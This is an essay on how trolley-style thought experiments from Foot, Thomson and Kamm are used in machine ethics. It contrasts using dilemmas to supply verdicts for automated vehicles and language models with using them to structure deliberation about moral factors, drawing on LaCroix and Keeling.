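# Trolley-style dilemmas in machine ethics: finding answers or structuring deliberation

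## Trolley cases, moral dilemmas and machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial systems should make morally significant choices. These systems include self-driving vehicles, weapons that select targets, care robots and, more recently, language models. The field also covers the more basic question of whether a machine can be a moral agent at all. Much of its material comes from moral philosophy. The best-known example is the trolley-style case, an imagined choice between a few options with stipulated outcomes, each of which harms someone. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

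People who design and judge machines disagree about what trolley cases are for. Some want to find the answer a machine should give, while others want to learn which considerations matter in the decision and where they conflict. The philosophers who invented the cases were asking a different question.

### The tram driver and the judge

The first trolley case appeared in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which examined a principle that Catholic writers had used in the abortion debate. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to aim at that harm, either as an end or as a means.

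Foot thought the doctrine drew its appeal from pairs of cases. In one pair, a judge faces rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compared the judge with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Both choices exchange one life for five. Foot assumed people would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most would be appalled at framing the innocent man, and she asked why their responses would differ.

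Retellings often pair the driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient for organs. Foot paired the driver with a judge instead. She mentions killing for "spare parts" only in passing, and compares it with a case in which doctors can give their whole supply of a scarce drug to one patient or a fifth of it to each of five others. The surgeon replaced the judge as the usual contrast only later, as Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays.

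Supporters of double effect can explain the difference between the tram and judge cases. The judge needs the innocent man to die, and would have to have him killed some other way if hanging failed. The driver doesn't need the man on the track to die, and it would be better if he survived by clinging to the tunnel wall. Foot came to think that the difference lay mainly in another distinction, between negative duties to refrain from injuring others and positive duties to bring them aid. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure someone on either track, so he faces two conflicting negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The judge faces a conflict between a negative duty and a positive one, because he would have to injure someone in order to bring aid to others.

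Foot needed a case in which the two explanations give different verdicts. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death is a side effect, so double effect gives no reason to treat this case differently from that of the scarce drug. Foot thought the cases plainly differed, and the distinction between injury and aid explains why. Still, she claimed only to have looked for "some of the currents that are pulling us back and forth". Elizabeth Anscombe, replying in the same issue of the journal, disputed one of Foot's starting points. She saw nothing wrong in giving all of the scarce drug to the one patient, since none of the five could complain that it was owed to him.

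### The bystander and the footbridge

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) compared the driver with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by transplanting the organs of a healthy young man, who refuses to give them up. Everyone she asked agreed that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. Foot's account seems to explain these judgments well, because the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die, whereas the driver must choose between killing one and killing five.

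Thomson then gave the choice to a bystander near the track, who can throw a switch after the driver faints. If the bystander does nothing, five people die, but the bystander has not killed them. Like the surgeon, the bystander must choose between killing one person and letting five die, yet Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch. If that is right, the claim that killing one is worse than letting five die cannot explain why the surgeon may not operate. Thomson therefore asked why the bystander may act when the surgeon may not.

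Thomson used a loop case to challenge the reply that the surgeon uses the young man, while the bystander would be just as glad to find the side track empty. In this case, the side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of the one large man on it will stop the trolley, so the bystander does need him to be there. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

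Thomson's own proposal had two parts, and the footbridge case illustrates the second. A trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone she asked said this would be wrong. Both the person who pushes him and the bystander who turns the switch would redirect an existing threat from five people to one. But pushing a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

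Foot and Thomson both began from verdicts, which are judgments that a particular option in a particular case is right, wrong or permissible. Most of these were case intuitions, immediate judgments made before applying any theory. Foot and Thomson treated the verdicts as data and looked for what explained them. Lillehammer therefore locates the trolley problem proper in the comparison of two cases with the same number of deaths but different verdicts, not in a single runaway tram case. The verdicts were also open to revision, as when Thomson later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley.

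### What a thought experiment consists of

Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, sets out a simple form that fits all these cases:

1. Someone introduces a scenario and a question.
2. The person doing the experiment thinks the scenario through and arrives at some result.
3. That person draws a conclusion about some target, such as a principle or a distinction.

Brun calls the first two steps the "core" thought experiment and all three together the "extended" one. In the tram driver case, the scenario is the tram with its two tracks, and the question is whether the driver may steer towards the one man. Suppose the result is that he may. To conclude from this that the number of lives matters morally, we must also assume that the difference in numbers is why steering is permissible, and a person could accept the verdict while denying that assumption.

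Several arguments can share the same core. Foot used her verdict on the driver in a dispute about double effect, and others have used it in disputes about whether numbers count. The second step also need not produce an intuition. A philosopher who accepts a strict prohibition on killing could infer from it that the driver may not steer towards the one man, whatever the philosopher's first reaction was.

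Brun also sorts thought experiments by how people use them. In an epistemic use, people use the scenario to argue for or against a claim. In a heuristic use, they explore by varying the scenario a little at a time and checking whether their judgment changes, as Thomson did when she moved from the driver to the bystander. This exploration reveals factors, which are features of an option that may matter morally, such as the number of people harmed or whether the agent does the harm or merely allows it. A factor's weight is how much it counts against other factors when they conflict.

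Foot's judge is an example. Framing the innocent man would save more lives, which counts in favour of it, but the judge would be inflicting the harm, which counts against it. Anyone who thinks the judge must refuse gives the second factor more weight, at least when five lives are weighed against one. The case does not settle what the judge should do at five thousand to one, and Foot remarked that what people would accept "when a great many people were involved is another matter".

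### Two meanings of "moral dilemma"

In ordinary speech, a moral dilemma is a hard choice, which may have a right answer that is difficult to find or painful to act on. Philosophers often mean something stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a dilemma as a situation in which an agent is required to do each of two actions and can do either, but not both. Whatever the agent does will be wrong in some way. Someone who has made two equally important but conflicting promises may face such a dilemma.

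Philosophers disagree about whether there are any dilemmas in this strict sense, partly because such dilemmas seem to lead to a contradiction. Suppose an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. According to one plausible rule, called agglomeration, an agent who ought to do each ought to do A and B together. According to another, "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The first rule implies that the agent ought to do A and B together, and the second implies that this is false.

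In *Ethical consistency*, first published in 1965, Bernard Williams accepted that duties can conflict but rejected agglomeration, the rule that if we ought to do each of two things, we ought to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that such conflicts are possible but finds this remedy too crude, because it blocks the rule even in harmless cases. Beirlaen would keep agglomeration and make its use conditional on "ought" implying "can". Ruth Barcan Marcus defended dilemmas differently in 1980. She defined a set of rules as consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world, so a conflict in the actual world may be bad luck and need not show a fault in the rules.

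As Foot describes him, the tram driver is in a dilemma only in the ordinary sense. He cannot avoid injuring someone, but there is something he should do. Thomson's bystander is harder to classify. Thomson held that turning the trolley is permissible but still wrongs the man on the side track, who never volunteered his life, and she thought many of the examples in Williams and Marcus should be treated the same way. If she is right, an agent can choose acceptably and still wrong someone. Writers on machine ethics use "dilemma" in both senses, often without saying which, and this contributes to a dispute over whether the cases have answers.

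### From trams to cars and language models

Work on machine ethics began before automated vehicles made trolley-style cases prominent in the field. One project from 2006, for example, was a prototype adviser on medical ethics. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, lists nearly forty works since 2009 that cite Foot's essay in connection with automated vehicles.

Trolley cases bear on self-driving cars because of how the cars choose a path. Cameras, radar and laser sensors supply data to software that detects objects, classifies them and predicts how they will move. Another component, the planner, compares possible paths and selects one. If every available path will hurt somebody, the car will still follow one of them, even if its makers ignored the question. Which path it follows will depend on how they programmed or trained it. LaCroix notes that this holds however rare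 such moments are. A human driver in the same position may react with no time to think, whereas the makers have months to consider what the car should do.

Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man, and asked why the judge may not do something similar. Writers on automated vehicles tend to describe one crash and ask what the car should do, so they are looking for the kind of verdict that Foot started from. The best-known attempt to collect such verdicts is the Moral Machine, an online survey with nearly 40 million recorded responses.

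Language models have since become a second main object of study. LaCroix mentions an early example, a dataset of ethical dilemmas that Lourie and colleagues released in 2020, aiming to give models a "basic ethical understanding". In some ways, the method suits language models better than cars. A researcher can describe a case to a model in ordinary sentences, whether it involves a crash, a broken promise or a medical decision. The model's reply can include reasons as well as a choice, whereas a car's planner outputs only a path.

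### One car case and two uses

LaCroix gives a simple example in which a car is about to crash and no trajectory will save everyone. It can hit a group of pedestrians on the road, or swerve into a barrier and kill the driver. Suppose there are three pedestrians and the driver is alone.

The verdict use of a dilemma means using it to obtain the answer a machine should give, or to score the answer it gives. In this case, the answer would be an instruction such as "swerve", which might come from a moral theory, a committee or a public survey. Engineers could then write the instruction into the planner, or train the planner on many cases with their answers attached. Evaluators could use the same material as a benchmark, which is a dataset with a measure of performance on it. A car whose choices matched the stored verdicts in 900 of 1,000 cases would score 90 per cent. LaCroix, citing 2020 work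 by Nallur, reports that testing systems on dilemmas is the most popular way of checking whether they behave ethically.

The structuring use of a dilemma is to identify the factors, conflicts and priorities in a decision, not to produce an answer. In the same crash, three lives are at stake on one side and one on the other, and only the person in the car chose to travel in it. Staying in lane and swerving may differ morally even when the harm is equal. It may also matter whether the pedestrians had a right to be on the road, which the description leaves out.

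The designers then alter the case. Someone who favours swerving to save three pedestrians might favour staying in lane if there were only one. That would suggest that numbers count for this person, and that something else, perhaps a special duty to the occupant or a reluctance to swerve, determines the choice when the numbers are equal. Using an empty car and replacing the barrier with a parked vehicle would help to distinguish these two explanations, because it removes the occupant but keeps the swerve. The designers end up with a set of factors, rough limits on their weights and a note of what they still need to find out.

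*The Problem with the Trolley Problem and the Need for Systems Thinking*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, would widen the exercise further by asking why the trolley's brakes failed, whether it had a horn and who cut the maintenance budget. It says the thought experiment's original function was to promote "ethical reflection and deliberation". Foot's purpose was narrower, since she was testing an explanation of verdicts she already held.

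Both uses can draw on the same judgments. If most people asked about the three pedestrians say that the car should swerve, a designer who wants a verdict can use that answer directly. A designer who wants to structure deliberation learns something from it only by comparing it with the answers to the altered cases.

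## Deciding what a dilemma should deliver

Before collecting trolley-style cases, a designer has to decide what they should produce. They could produce an answer for the machine to match, an explanation of why people answer as they do, or a general account of what makes an act right. The decision affects which cases to write, whom to consult and what counts as a useful reply. Much of the disagreement about what the cases should produce is over whether they have right answers and whether anyone can know them.

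### Answers for a machine to match

Using a dilemma to reach a verdict requires an answer that is either correct or accepted. Researchers have looked both for correct answers, which hold whatever people think of them, and for accepted answers, which some suitable group endorses.

The philosopher Derek Leben looked to moral theory for a correct answer. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes Leben's 2017 algorithm, in which the car compares everyone's chances of survival under each available act and picks the act that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. The calculation doesn't use anyone's opinion about the crash. Suppose a pedestrian has a 20 per cent chance of surviving and the occupant has a 90 per cent chance if the car stays in lane, and these chances become 95 and 40 per cent if it swerves. The car swerves, because that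 raises the lowest chance from 20 to 40 per cent.

Others have settled for accepted answers. LaCroix cites a 2017 proposal by Sütfeld and colleagues that ethical models for automated vehicles should aim to match the decisions people make in the same context. A year later, Noothigattu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Moral Machine survey, proposed combining people's opinions on dilemmas through a kind of vote. They offered this as a way to proceed without agreed moral principles. That is the main attraction of accepted answers, because a survey can supply one for any case somebody can describe.

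Researchers often don't make clear which kind of answer they have in mind. Bonnemains and colleagues reasoned in 2018 that classic dilemmas had already served as a basis for ethical reasoning, so it seemed legitimate to start from some of them when designing automated ethical judgement. But people can reason from a dilemma without assuming that it has an answer, and LaCroix thinks philosophers have done so.

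### The charge of a category mistake

LaCroix argues that anyone who validates a machine with dilemmas has misunderstood what kind of thing a dilemma is. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers use thought experiments as "intuition pumps", Daniel Dennett's term for stories that draw out a family of intuitions through variations on a basic case.
2. When people respond differently to two variations, the philosopher looks for the difference between the cases that accounts for this.
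3. The conclusion is therefore a conditional: if your intuitions are roughly such-and-such, then a certain distinction explains why.
4. This conditional does not tell anyone which option is right. People with other intuitions do not refute it, and it does not show that they are mistaken.
5. A moral dilemma has no right answer, by design.
6. To validate a machine is to compare its choices with right answers, so using dilemmas for this purpose is a category mistake.

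On this reading, Foot showed roughly that if you think the tram driver may steer towards the one man but the judge may not frame an innocent one, the distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them explains why you think so. Someone who would frame the innocent man has different intuitions, and Foot did not show that person to be wrong.

LaCroix supports the argument with a comparison from the theory of knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified, true belief but do not seem to have knowledge. A familiar example of this type is someone who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers concluded that knowledge cannot simply be justified true belief. LaCroix replies that the cases work only on readers who share the intuition that knowledge is missing, so their success is a sociological fact about philosophers.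 If the whole profession had rigidly defined knowledge as justified true belief, Gettier's cases would not have been counterexamples.

In a footnote, LaCroix grants that dilemmas could serve to validate machines if somebody had established a calculation of utility as the correct moral theory, but nobody has. He also considers that people who deny that there are objective moral facts might call survey data the closest thing to a measure of ethical behaviour. He accepts this but thinks it misses his complaint that researchers tend to measure what people think and then present the result as a measure of what is right.

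### Hard questions and questions without answers

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which LaCroix states in two ways within one sentence. He first writes that a dilemma has no clear solution by design, then corrects this to say that it poses an inherently difficult problem. If no option is right, no dataset could ever contain the right one, but somebody might solve a problem that is merely difficult.

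A difficult or disputed question can still have an answer. A jury may split over whether a defendant committed a burglary, but he either did it or he didn't. Perhaps moral questions are different because there are no moral facts for an answer to match. Showing that would take a separate argument, which would apply to easy moral questions as much as to hard ones and wouldn't depend on how philosophers design trolley cases.

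The fifth step would be justified if trolley cases were dilemmas in the strict sense, but Foot's tram case is not one. Foot wrote that when the choice is between injuring one person and injuring many, there seems to be "only one rational course of action". She used the case to show that her theory of duties could also handle a situation in which it seems right to count lives. She never offered it as a moral quandary, as FitzPatrick (2023) points out in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*.

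Foot also applied verdicts about imaginary cases to real ones. In one example, a fat man is stuck in the entrance of a cave, trapping a party of explorers inside as floodwater rises. All of them will drown, including him, unless the others blast him out with dynamite, which will kill him. Foot compared this with a pregnancy in which mother and child will both die unless doctors perform an operation that kills the child. She thought the operation would be justified, whatever method the doctors used, and treated this verdict as a serious objection to the view that it is never permissible to intend the death of an innocent person.

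Foot's wording gives LaCroix's reading some support. Foot presents her conclusion as being about what determines "what we say in these cases", which could be read as a claim about the people who say it. But the conditional in the third step covers only why people hold a verdict, not why the verdict is true. Thomson's 1985 objection to Foot, which uses the bystander case, succeeds only if the bystander really is permitted to turn the trolley, whatever people think.

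LaCroix could restate the objection as a demand for consistency, so that anyone who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley has to give up the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die. A designer could learn something from this, since people often hold principles and verdicts that conflict. But it is still weaker than Thomson's conclusion that the principle is false.

The comparison with Gettier has a similar weakness. A community that decided to call every justified true belief "knowledge" would have changed the word's meaning, but its members could still ask how reading a working clock differs from getting the right time by luck from a broken one. And if thought experiments reveal only what philosophers happen to think, that is true of all thought experiments, including those that aren't dilemmas. The argument then depends far more on a general distrust of intuitions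 about cases, which some philosophers do hold, than on anything specific to dilemmas.

### Thomson changes her verdict

LaCroix writes that in a moral dilemma there are only intuitions and theories about what causes them. Thomson's later work is hard to describe in those terms. In 1976 and 1985, she held that someone who is not driving the trolley may turn it onto the one workman. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she withdrew this verdict and argued for the change.

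Mahon (2021), in *Murderer At The Switch*, recounts how the change came about. Alex Friedman, a graduate student of Thomson's, had examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem, including Thomson's, and found that none worked. Friedman suggested that philosophers had failed to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley because it isn't true that he may.

Thomson supported this suggestion with a new case, in which the bystander has three options. He can do nothing and let the five die, throw the switch to the right and kill one workman, or throw it to the left and be killed himself. Thomson thought that if a good deed requires a sacrifice, a person who wants to do it and is able to make the sacrifice himself may do it only that way, other things being equal. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman. Morality doesn't require him to give up his own life for five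 strangers either, but if he is unwilling to, he must let the five die.

She then took away the left-hand track, which restores the original case. Thomson thought a bystander who would not have sacrificed himself, given the chance, could not "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice somebody else. A bystander who would have sacrificed himself still cannot assume that the workman is equally altruistic, and the workman has not consented to die and has no duty to consent. Thomson concluded that neither bystander may turn the trolley. This removed her objection to Foot's view that the difference between killing and letting die explains the cases, and she returned to that view.

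Thomson did not change her mind about drivers. She described a motorist whose brakes fail with five people on the street ahead, and who can steer right and kill one person or steer left and kill himself. If he simply lets go of the wheel, she wrote, he "runs the five down and kills them" (quoted in Kamm 2013, *Who Turned the Trolley?*), and he cannot plausibly claim to have let them die. She still thought that a driver who can only hit five people or one must turn towards the one. An automated car that is itself about to hit a group of people is in something like the motorist's position. A car that could swerve to block another vehicle is closer to the bystander, and Thomson's two verdicts on the bystander would require opposite actions from it.

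Several philosophers think Thomson should have kept her earlier view. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects to inferring what a person may do from what that person can decently feel entitled to do. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives could hardly feel entitled to blacken a stranger's toenail to save them, yet ought to do it if the five would otherwise die. Shaver's other example is a president who avoided military service when young. Whether this president may introduce a draft depends on the reasons for and against a draft, not on the president's own record.

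Thomson might answer that a person is required to accept a blackened toenail but isn't required to die. Shaver therefore considers the principle that I may impose a cost on someone else only if I would have had a duty to bear it myself. This principle gives the results Thomson wants in both cases. Shaver replies that we are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than we are of the principle. Shaver thus treats the verdict about the bystander as evidence against the principle, although Thomson had come to doubt that verdict.

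FitzPatrick objected in 2009 that equality does not demand as much as Thomson claimed. In his view, I can respect you as an equal while sacrificing you, as long as I accept that you would have had the same right to sacrifice me if our positions were reversed. Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, calls this the law of the jungle because it favours whoever is at the switch. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* (Graham, 2017) also rejects Thomson's later position, while Mahon defends it and argues that Kant's moral theory leads to the same prohibition.

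Di Nucci also tested whether the three-option case changes people's minds. In an earlier survey by Marc Hauser, around 90 per cent of respondents judged that the bystander may turn the trolley. Di Nucci presented Thomson's three-option case and then the original one to people who did not know the trolley cases. In the original case, about 61 per cent chose to let the five die. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a person can think an act permissible and still choose not to do it. But the gap is large, and Di Nucci takes it to support Thomson, reasoning that people who have just considered sacrificing themselves may recognise that they should not do to the workman what they would not do to themselves.

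He acknowledges that the intuitions may instead be unstable and depend on the order of the cases. The numbers alone can't distinguish these explanations, because an argument and an order effect would both change people's answers. Researchers would also have to examine the reasons people give and whether the new judgment lasts. Either way, a survey about only the original case would have found a large majority for turning the trolley but would not have shown how easily that majority disappears.

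Thomson constructed the three-option case to show that a particular verdict was mistaken, and her critics replied with cases meant to show that it wasn't. This counts against the claim about design, but it doesn't prove that the bystander case has a right answer. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can describe the exchange as people bringing their attitudes into line with one another.

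### What is left of the objection

Without the words "by design", LaCroix's objection becomes a claim about what we know. To validate a machine, we need an answer we have good reason to trust, and in many dilemmas we don't have one. In the bystander case, for example, Kamm and FitzPatrick think the bystander may turn the trolley, Mahon thinks he must not, and Lillehammer notes that Helen Frowe has argued that he must. An evaluator scoring a machine on this case would have three incompatible answers to choose from, each carefully defended in print.

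This version also fits better with LaCroix's own footnote. More information cannot fix a category mistake. No discovery, for example, would make it sensible to ask what the number seven weighs. If an established moral theory would make it legitimate to validate machines with dilemmas, then dilemmas can have right answers, and the problem is that we have not established them. LaCroix might say that a case would stop being a dilemma once a theory had settled it. But then whether a case is a dilemma depends on what we currently know about morality, and whoever wrote it cannot guarantee that it will remain one.

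The footnote may also ask for too much. People can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about theory. Foot thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man because he ought to do the least injury he can. A utilitarian would agree because four more people survive. Thomson still thought a driver may turn the trolley after changing her mind about the bystander. A designer can be fairly confident of this verdict without knowing which of their theories is right. The agreement isn't complete, though. Thomson suspected that the philosopher John Taurek, who doubted that numbers should count, would tell the driver to toss a coin.

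So the objection is stronger against some test cases than others, and a designer has to consider them one at a time. It also helps to check whether a verdict requires an action or only permits it. Foot said that the driver should turn, whereas Thomson in 1976 thought only that he may. A machine that stays on course has made a mistake if turning is required, but if turning is only permissible, staying on course may be permissible too, and marking it wrong could be an error in the test.

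LaCroix's complaint about surveys doesn't depend on the claim about design. Suppose 80 per cent of respondents say that a car should swerve, and the car swerves. The evaluator has learned that the car did what most respondents said it should, but not whether swerving was right, even if that question has an answer. This result is enough for someone who only wants the car to behave as the public expects, provided that the report describes the test in those terms.

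### A criterion of rightness without a procedure

Keeling also thinks that designers have misused trolley cases, but draws a different lesson. He discusses four arguments for dismissing the cases as irrelevant to automated vehicles. One of them, which he calls the Impossible Deliberation Argument, concerns what a dilemma can deliver. (The others concern whether such crashes happen, how they differ from real ones and whether the problem is really a political one.)

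The argument starts from how engineers build the software. A top-down system follows explicit rules, while a bottom-up system, such as a neural network, learns from examples and has no explicit rules to consult. Johannes Himmelreich, one of the philosophers who make the argument, observes that trolley cases suit top-down design, but bottom-up methods are prominent in current practice. A car with no place for explicit rules cannot deliberate using one derived from trolley cases.

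Keeling concedes that this objection is decisive against what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the acts that the car may perform. Leben's algorithm is an example. Keeling faults it for needing a top-down system and for assuming that each person's chance of survival is known, when even the number of people involved may be uncertain.

The fault about knowledge seems the more serious. A bottom-up design does not by itself rule out the verdict use, because engineers can train a network on thousands of crashes, each labeled with the preferred option, without writing down a rule. But a trolley case stipulates who will die, whereas a planner has only uncertain estimates, however engineers build it. An answer to the trolley case may not settle how the planner should act on those estimates.

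Keeling responds with a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, whether or not anyone consults it when choosing. A decision procedure is the steps an agent or machine follows to select an act. Utilitarians think that acts are right to the extent that they promote utility, which is roughly people's overall well-being. That doesn't mean people should calculate utility before they act. They might do more good by cultivating gratitude and beneficence and acting on those. If so, then by the utilitarian criterion they should follow a decision procedure that makes no reference to utility.

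Keeling thinks an ethics for automated vehicles should be a criterion, an account of which factors make a car's act right or wrong in a collision. Designers of collision optimisation algorithms assume instead that it has to be a decision procedure. The car does not have to use Keeling's criterion. Engineers, philosophers and other interested parties use it while the car is in development to work through the ethical implications of technical decisions, a process known as value-sensitive design.

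His example is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, killing one person may be justified when the event that kills them also saves a greater number, but not when that event is merely a means to the rescue. Turning the trolley away from the five both saves them and kills the one. On the footbridge, the trolley stops because it hits the man, so the principle rules out pushing him.

Keeling doesn't say how a design team would apply this, but one can imagine an example. Suppose a runaway lorry is heading for a crowd, and an automated car could stop it by pushing a smaller, occupied car into its path. This resembles the footbridge case, so a team that accepted Kamm's principle could exclude the manoeuvre from the car's options. The team could still let the car steer itself away from a crowd and towards one person, because the turn would save the crowd directly. With this difference built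 into the available manoeuvres, the planner would never need to distinguish a means from a side effect.

A criterion of this kind comes from verdicts on cases. Kamm says that trolley cases look artificial because philosophers construct them "like scientific experiments", so that one theory permits an act that another forbids. She tests Foot's explanation in this way and finds that it permits too much. In one case, the tram driver can stop the tram only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man from a bridge into its path. Foot's reasoning seems to allow this, because the driver would be killing one person instead of killing five, but Kamm judges it impermissible. She also judges it impermissible to set off a bomb that would stop the tram but kill someone nearby with a flying fragment.

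Kamm also thinks that Foot's explanation permits too little. Suppose the driver has been thrown clear and is now standing beside a switch. He is no longer driving the tram into anyone, so if he did nothing he would be letting the five die, but Kamm thinks he may still turn the tram. She takes the cases to suggest that it matters both whether the agent would otherwise kill and how the agent brings about a death.

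Keeling's position therefore relies on verdicts much more than LaCroix's does. LaCroix can treat a verdict as a fact about the person who gives it, while Keeling needs at least some verdicts to be good evidence about what is right. Any doubt about those verdicts is also a reason to doubt the criterion they support. Kamm's principle allows the bystander to turn the trolley, so if Thomson was right in 2008, the principle is too permissive for agents who would otherwise only let people die. Keeling says he isn't defending the principle, only offering it as an example of what a design team ought to consider.

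A moral criterion also has to be turned into a decision procedure that a car can use. Utilitarians can naturally choose the procedure that produces the most utility, but it is less obvious how to choose one using Kamm's principle. A planner that violates the principle once in a million journeys might kill fewer people overall than one that never violates it. Her principle is about single acts, so a team comparing the two planners would have to decide how much each violation counts.

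### What the designer does next

In the earlier example, a car can either hit three pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its only occupant. A designer who wants a verdict has to find an answer and record its source. If the answer came from a theory, the designer should check whether rival theories lead to the same one. If it came from a survey, the designer should ask the question in more than one order and describe the result as a measure of public agreement. In both cases, the designer should label swerving as required or merely allowed. The case is ready for training or scoring only after these steps.

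LaCroix would have the designer use the case to structure deliberation, without labelling any choice as correct, by varying the details of the crash until people's intuitions change. The resulting list of factors describes how people respond, but it doesn't show that any choice the car makes is right.

On Keeling's approach, the designer would make many of the same changes but use the answers to test a proposed criterion. If the criterion is that only the number of deaths matters, the designer looks for a version of the crash in which minimising deaths seems clearly wrong, and revises the criterion if there is one. The designer then gives the resulting criterion to the engineers while they can still change which manoeuvres the car can make and what its planner takes into account.

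The three designers would also respond differently to a change of mind like Thomson's. Suppose a new argument persuades them that a car may not kill its own occupant to save pedestrians. The first has to relabel the stored cases and retrain or rescore the system. The second has no labels to correct and adds the argument to the record as something that changes people's judgments. The third has to work out whether the criterion can accommodate the new verdict and, if it can't, which design decisions depended on that criterion.

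## Building cases that show which factors matter

A designer who wants to learn about factors needs at least two cases at a time. The usual method has four steps:

1. Describe two cases that are alike in every respect but one.
2. Judge both cases and see whether the verdicts differ.
3. If they do, infer that people are responding to the respect in which the cases differ.
4. Ask whether that respect could plausibly matter morally.

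The last step is easy to skip. If people were more willing to let a car hit a red-haired pedestrian than a dark-haired one, the first three steps would add hair colour to the list of factors, and only the fourth would remove it.

Philosophers also use such pairs to argue that a factor does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a famous pair of cases that James Rachels presented in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

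Scott Hill objected that even this simple pair of cases differs in a second way, because Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill added a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway. This man seems worse than Smith or Jones, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Kamm instead questioned the verdict. She thinks that if taking a life could bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith for that purpose but not Jones.

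Warren Quinn thought Rachels should have compared how hard killing and letting die are to justify, not how bad they are when unjustified. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. Similarly, killing may be much harder to justify than letting die even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. A designer who wants to know what a car may do should therefore not ask respondents how much blame the car deserves.

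### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling uses a crash case to test the view that harm is all that matters. In 2019, Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that trolley dilemmas were very unlikely to help cars avoid it. Keeling agrees that the cases won't make cars better at avoiding harm, but he thinks they can still show whether avoiding harm is all that matters in how a car drives.

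In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, the collision will kill him but deflect the skid, leaving the pedestrians unharmed. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to intervene and kill him would be too demanding. He concludes that it also seems to matter whether the car does harm or merely allows it.

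The case is stronger as a counterexample than as evidence for that second factor. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that cars must always do the least harm, provided the verdict about the case is right. But De Freitas and colleagues may not have claimed that much, since a "main" goal need not be the only one.

The two options also differ in more than whether the car does harm or allows it. Hitting the motorcyclist is a means of saving the crowd, and he is the threat to them, though he may be blameless. Many non-utilitarians accept a constraint that Kamm (2024) describes as one on harming "nonthreatening people", which might not protect him. A designer would need further versions of the crash to isolate the difference between doing and allowing harm.

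### Kamm's principle and four versions of a crash

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which rules out killing someone by a mere means to saving others, came from many such comparisons. The original trolley case seems to conflict with it, because turning the trolley looks like a means too. Kamm answers this in her wording of the principle, quoted in Metapsychology's review of her book *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*. An act is permissible if the greater good, or a component of it, leads to the lesser harm, and so is an act whose means have that good as their "non-causal flip side". In the circumstances, the trolley's moving away is the five's being free of the threat, rather than a cause of their being free of it at some later moment.

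Four versions of a crash show how this differs from Foot's explanation. In each, three pedestrians will die unless the car does something that kills a passing motorcyclist, who is riding normally and threatens nobody.

| The crash | If only harm counts | Foot's distinction | Kamm's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry is heading for the pedestrians. The car can knock it away from them and towards the rider. | Must act | Must not act | May act |
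| A lorry is heading for the pedestrians. The car can stop it by pushing the rider into its path. | Must act | Must not act | Must not act |
| The car's brakes have failed and it is heading for the pedestrians. It can steer away and hit the rider. | Must act | Should act | May act |
| The car's brakes have failed and it is heading for the pedestrians. Only the impact with the rider will stop it in time. | Must act | Should act | Must not act |

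Foot's explanation depends on whether the car would otherwise kill the pedestrians or let them die, so it separates the first two versions from the last two. Kamm's depends on how the rider's death comes about. The first and last versions are informative because the two explanations give opposite results there. Someone who thinks the car may knock the lorry away has reason to doubt Foot's explanation, and someone who thinks the car may use the rider to stop itself has reason to doubt Kamm's.

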